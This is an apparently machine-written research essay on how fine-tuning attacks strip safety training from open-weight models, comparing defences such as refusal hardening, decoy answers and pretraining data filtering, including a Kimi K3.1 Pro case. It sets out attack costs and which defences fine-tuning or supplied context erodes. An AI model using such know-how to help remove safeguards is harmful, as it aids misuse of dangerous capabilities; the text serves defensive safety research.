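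Defending a chat model's refusals can also add only a limited amount of work for an attacker. An attacker who can't remove the refusals could take the base model, if the developer has released it, and train it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful reinforcement learning, estimates that instruction training from scratch takes 500 to 2,560 processor-hours, while its harmful fine-tuning attacks took 1.00 to 1.83 hours on one graphics processor.

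At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the first route would cost $2 to $4 and the second about $1,000 to $5,000. So even if a defence protected refusals perfectly, many individuals and most criminal groups could still afford the second route, though it requires more skill. These figures are for ordinary open models, and attacking a model with trillions of parameters would cost much more.

Defences are most likely to work against people who make little effort or mean no harm. Booster's success against a weak attack suggests that a defence could help when an honest company's training data accidentally contains a little harmful material. CRL also reduced the average harmfulness of Llama 3 8B Instruct after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Qi's team and Rosati's both distinguish such accidental damage from a deliberate attack, and accept that a defence can be useful against accidental damage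 even if it doesn't stop a deliberate attack.

Making safeguards harder to remove deters attackers less when they can share the results. One skilled person, perhaps motivated by curiosity or reputation, can remove a model's safeguards and upload the altered version for everyone else to download. Hugging Face hosts thousands of such models. Even the least skilled users can then use the altered model without having to break the defence themselves.

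Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined safety claim to the rating on a household safe, which may certify that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model could specify the attacker's methods and computing budget, which would be more informative than calling the model tamper-resistant. But 15 minutes of resistance is useful for a safe because somebody may interrupt the burglar, while an attacker training a downloaded model at home can continue without interruption.

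The cheap attacks in these studies mostly restored a model's willingness to answer or knowledge it still had. Cost might matter more to an attacker teaching a model a new skill, because each failed run is more expensive. A defence that spoiled most of those runs could make the attack more expensive even if the attacker eventually succeeded. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for data would hinder attackers, and none of the retests measured the cost of teaching a protected model a new skill.

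Another approach is to make the model's harmful answers unreliable. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a model that gives decoy answers with critical errors once an attacker has removed its safeguards. In tests, an attacker could weaken this defense by training the model on correct, harmless examples. Before this training, the share of answers with critical errors was 63 percentage points higher than in an unprotected model. A small amount of training reduced the gap to 16.5 points, and ten times as much reduced it to 8.3.

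The repaired model didn't give more correct answers, although the result resembles the erosion of the other defences. It mostly replaced the errors with omissions and vague statements, so an attacker would be less likely to be misled but no closer to having correct instructions. Its accuracy on harmless biology protocols also fell. The test covered only one model and one type of repair, and the attacker had no correct information about the dangerous subject to train on. An attacker with such information might be able to correct the decoys directly.

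## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Most of the defences that independent researchers broke were applied to models that had already learned the dangerous material, so an attacker only had to get the model to reveal it. If the developer keeps the material out of pretraining, removing refusals produces a model that complies with requests but has learned little about the subject. The attacker then has to find accurate text and train the model on it long enough for the model to learn the material.

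### How the filter worked

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific text and instruction-following examples. They wanted the models not to learn the biology that WMDP tests, such as the genetics of dangerous viruses. These facts are close to what weapons work requires but fairly harmless in themselves.

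The full filter had two stages:

1. A language model listed specialised terms from 15,231 papers on the hazardous subjects. The team kept 6,178 terms that were common in those papers compared with general biology papers. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document and decided whether to discard it.

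The keyword stage alone removed 8.4% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.4% of the documents in the last part of training. Adding the classifier in the last part cut the share removed to 5.0%. Models trained on filtered data saw some of the remaining text twice, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute used.

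The keyword stage was deliberately broad. On a labelled test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so a model trained this way might lack knowledge that a medical company would find useful. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents wastes good text.

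Filters also miss some harmful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling of enormous data sets as the main difficulty. It describes an alternative in which the developer steers hazardous knowledge into particular parameters during training and then deletes those parameters. In one earlier study, this approach still worked when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

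### Hazardous and general knowledge

The standard WMDP biology test is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and on 32% of the questions, three language models all chose the right answer without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the list of choices and instead measures which answer the model gives the highest probability. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

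The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter on web text | Filter on last part | Hazardous, choices shown | Hazardous, choices hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
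| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

All four filtered models scored close to chance when the answer choices were hidden. They still scored about 10 points above chance when the choices were shown, perhaps because general biology knowledge and test-taking tricks help a model rule out wrong answers.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The best filtered model had a higher average score, but almost all of the gain came from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model. TAR lowered general knowledge much more than filtering did.

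The unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. The team stopped adding training data once that model passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and current open models are far more capable. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the hazardous subjects, in two passes totalling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs adjusted all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted throughout, and the team estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much training as the best defences added after pretraining.

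This test was demanding in some ways. The filter's keywords came from the same collection of papers as the attack text, so that text closely matched the material left out of the models' training. The collection also included papers that some of the test questions were based on. None of the ten earlier studies in the team's comparison had run an attack for more than 3,000 steps.

Harmless fine-tuning gives further evidence that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge. Training them on Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous knowledge. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text after the model has learned it. Harmless training had also brought back hidden knowledge in models protected by RepNoise and TAR.

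The result doesn't rule out a better attack. O'Brien and colleagues report averages over the four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. In a related experiment, a small change to the training schedule made attacks slightly more successful. The team also found that disturbing the models' activations, without any retraining, was surprisingly effective when the answer choices were shown but didn't work when they were hidden, so those gains may have come from test-taking tricks.

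The attack's 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. They say WMDP's questions and text collections cost over $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But the attack text consisted of existing scientific papers, and some of that money presumably went to experts for writing questions. The team acknowledges that nobody understands well how much the quality of an attacker's data matters.

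Developers may be able to make the attacker's job even harder by adding training steps that suppress the unwanted knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on text without medical material and interspersed steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical literature. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one trained only on filtered text to predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. Larger models had a better trade-off between resisting this fine-tuning and predicting ordinary text.

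Medicine is too broad for most developers to leave out of training, so DETER is more a test of the method than a template for a product. Predicting the wording of medical papers is also different from using the knowledge in them. It would be useful to check whether DETER's resistance comes partly from unstable training, as TAR's does.

### What filtering did not stop

A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

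The team points out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. This is reassuring when the person needs only simple facts, but less so when a capable model can explain a paper, combine it with others and spot mistakes in a plan. In OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, much of the biology version's improvement came from web browsing.

Teaching the models false biology didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with subtle or obvious errors, then added the altered papers to the last part of training. This training slightly slowed the attacks on one test but often raised the models' scores on other tests of hazardous knowledge. The team suspects that even false biology text made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

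Filtering also seems to work badly against undesirable behaviour, as opposed to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text with harmful content removed. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites two studies in which removing undesired content made it harder to get models to refuse correctly on that subject.

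One explanation, suggested by O'Brien and colleagues, is that a model can learn to be abusive or comply with harmful requests from almost any text, because neither behaviour requires precise knowledge. The details of a laboratory method appear in only a few documents. It may therefore be just as easy to make a filtered model comply as any other, with filtering providing protection by limiting how much help the model can then give.

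### Whether teaching changes more than unlocking

Teaching a model a subject missing from its training data seems more likely to damage its other abilities than removing its refusals does, because it takes much more training. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained filtered models on about 80,000 passages, twice each, and they still resisted it.

This is unconfirmed because O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge during their attacks but not general ability. The closest evidence comes from a separate exercise in which they fine-tuned one filtered and one unfiltered model on 98,764 harmless multiple-choice documents, to check that unfamiliarity with the format wasn't lowering the filtered model's score. MMLU scores fell by 3.2 points in the filtered model and 2.1 in the unfiltered one, while scores on a reading test rose by 7.6 and 9.7 points, respectively. These changes are modest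 and come from single runs, and the training taught a format rather than a new body of knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* did not test whether fine-tuning changes a model's persona. Its models had no chat training, so they had no assistant character to change and no trained refusals to lose. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned on biology doesn't answer the question either, because the original model had already learned a good deal of biology despite its reduced share of biology data.

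The persona and belief accounts of emergent misalignment both predict little change from training on scientific papers, because the papers are mostly accurate and their authors aren't deceiving or threatening anyone. The bigger concern for an attacker is that this training could erode earlier training. A chat model trained for 10,000 steps to continue scientific papers could become less likely to answer questions, less polite, and less likely to refuse requests on other subjects.

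The damage needn't be severe, since Kaczér and colleagues' model learned to answer questions in Faroese even though training penalized it for drifting from the original model. Learning to work reliably in a technical field might require larger changes.

Researchers could test this directly, because the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models are public. They could give both the same chat training, teach both the same harmless stand-in for hazardous biology, and compare how their coherence, refusals and character change. A third model with only its refusals removed would show how much of the change comes from teaching the new material.

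### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a form of data filtering on a model near the frontier. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with more post-training. It traced the rise to security material mixed into general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

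Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. With three attempts per task, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model can still write most of the exploits.

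Constantin reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The version without the cuts scored 57.2 points higher, and the released version scored 47.7 points higher. So the released version gained about five-sixths as much, even though Moonshot had removed the security data it found.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a weaker test of ignorance than *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot AI removed data only late in training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining. The removed data might mainly have given it practice in using that knowledge.

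No one has yet published evidence on whether fine-tuning restores the lost 9.5 points, and the weights became public only in November. An attacker would be giving more practice to a model that already solves four-fifths of the tasks, which sounds much easier than teaching it a subject missing from its training. But OpenAI's training on 264 security puzzles barely improved gpt-oss, so the choice of training tasks probably matters a lot.

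Few attackers would have much reason to try. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so someone who wanted a little more hacking ability could download that instead. The filtered model is also highly capable as released. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

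### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Writing an exploit and repairing software both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program does with unexpected input, and debugging until something works. A developer could therefore remove every document that mentions hacking and still train a model with most of the skills needed to write exploits. Removing the programming data as well would ruin the model for programming, which is one of the main uses of language models.

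The hazardous part of biology is easier to separate because much of it consists of particular facts and methods that a model doesn't need to be good at programming, law or school maths. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list includes ordinary medical terms, so the separation isn't clean, but the general scores barely fell.

Missing skill is also easier to replace in cybersecurity than in biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can learn by trial and error without anyone writing down the answers. Checking a biological method can take weeks in a laboratory, which leaves an attacker more dependent on accurate text. That text often lacks practical laboratory knowledge, an obstacle that exists whether or not the training data is filtered.

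These differences make filtering a more promising safeguard against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, but perhaps only for a time. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune a model on the missing data or put that data in the prompt. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to become less effective as models improve, and argues that a lasting solution would also have to stop a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it when a user supplies it.
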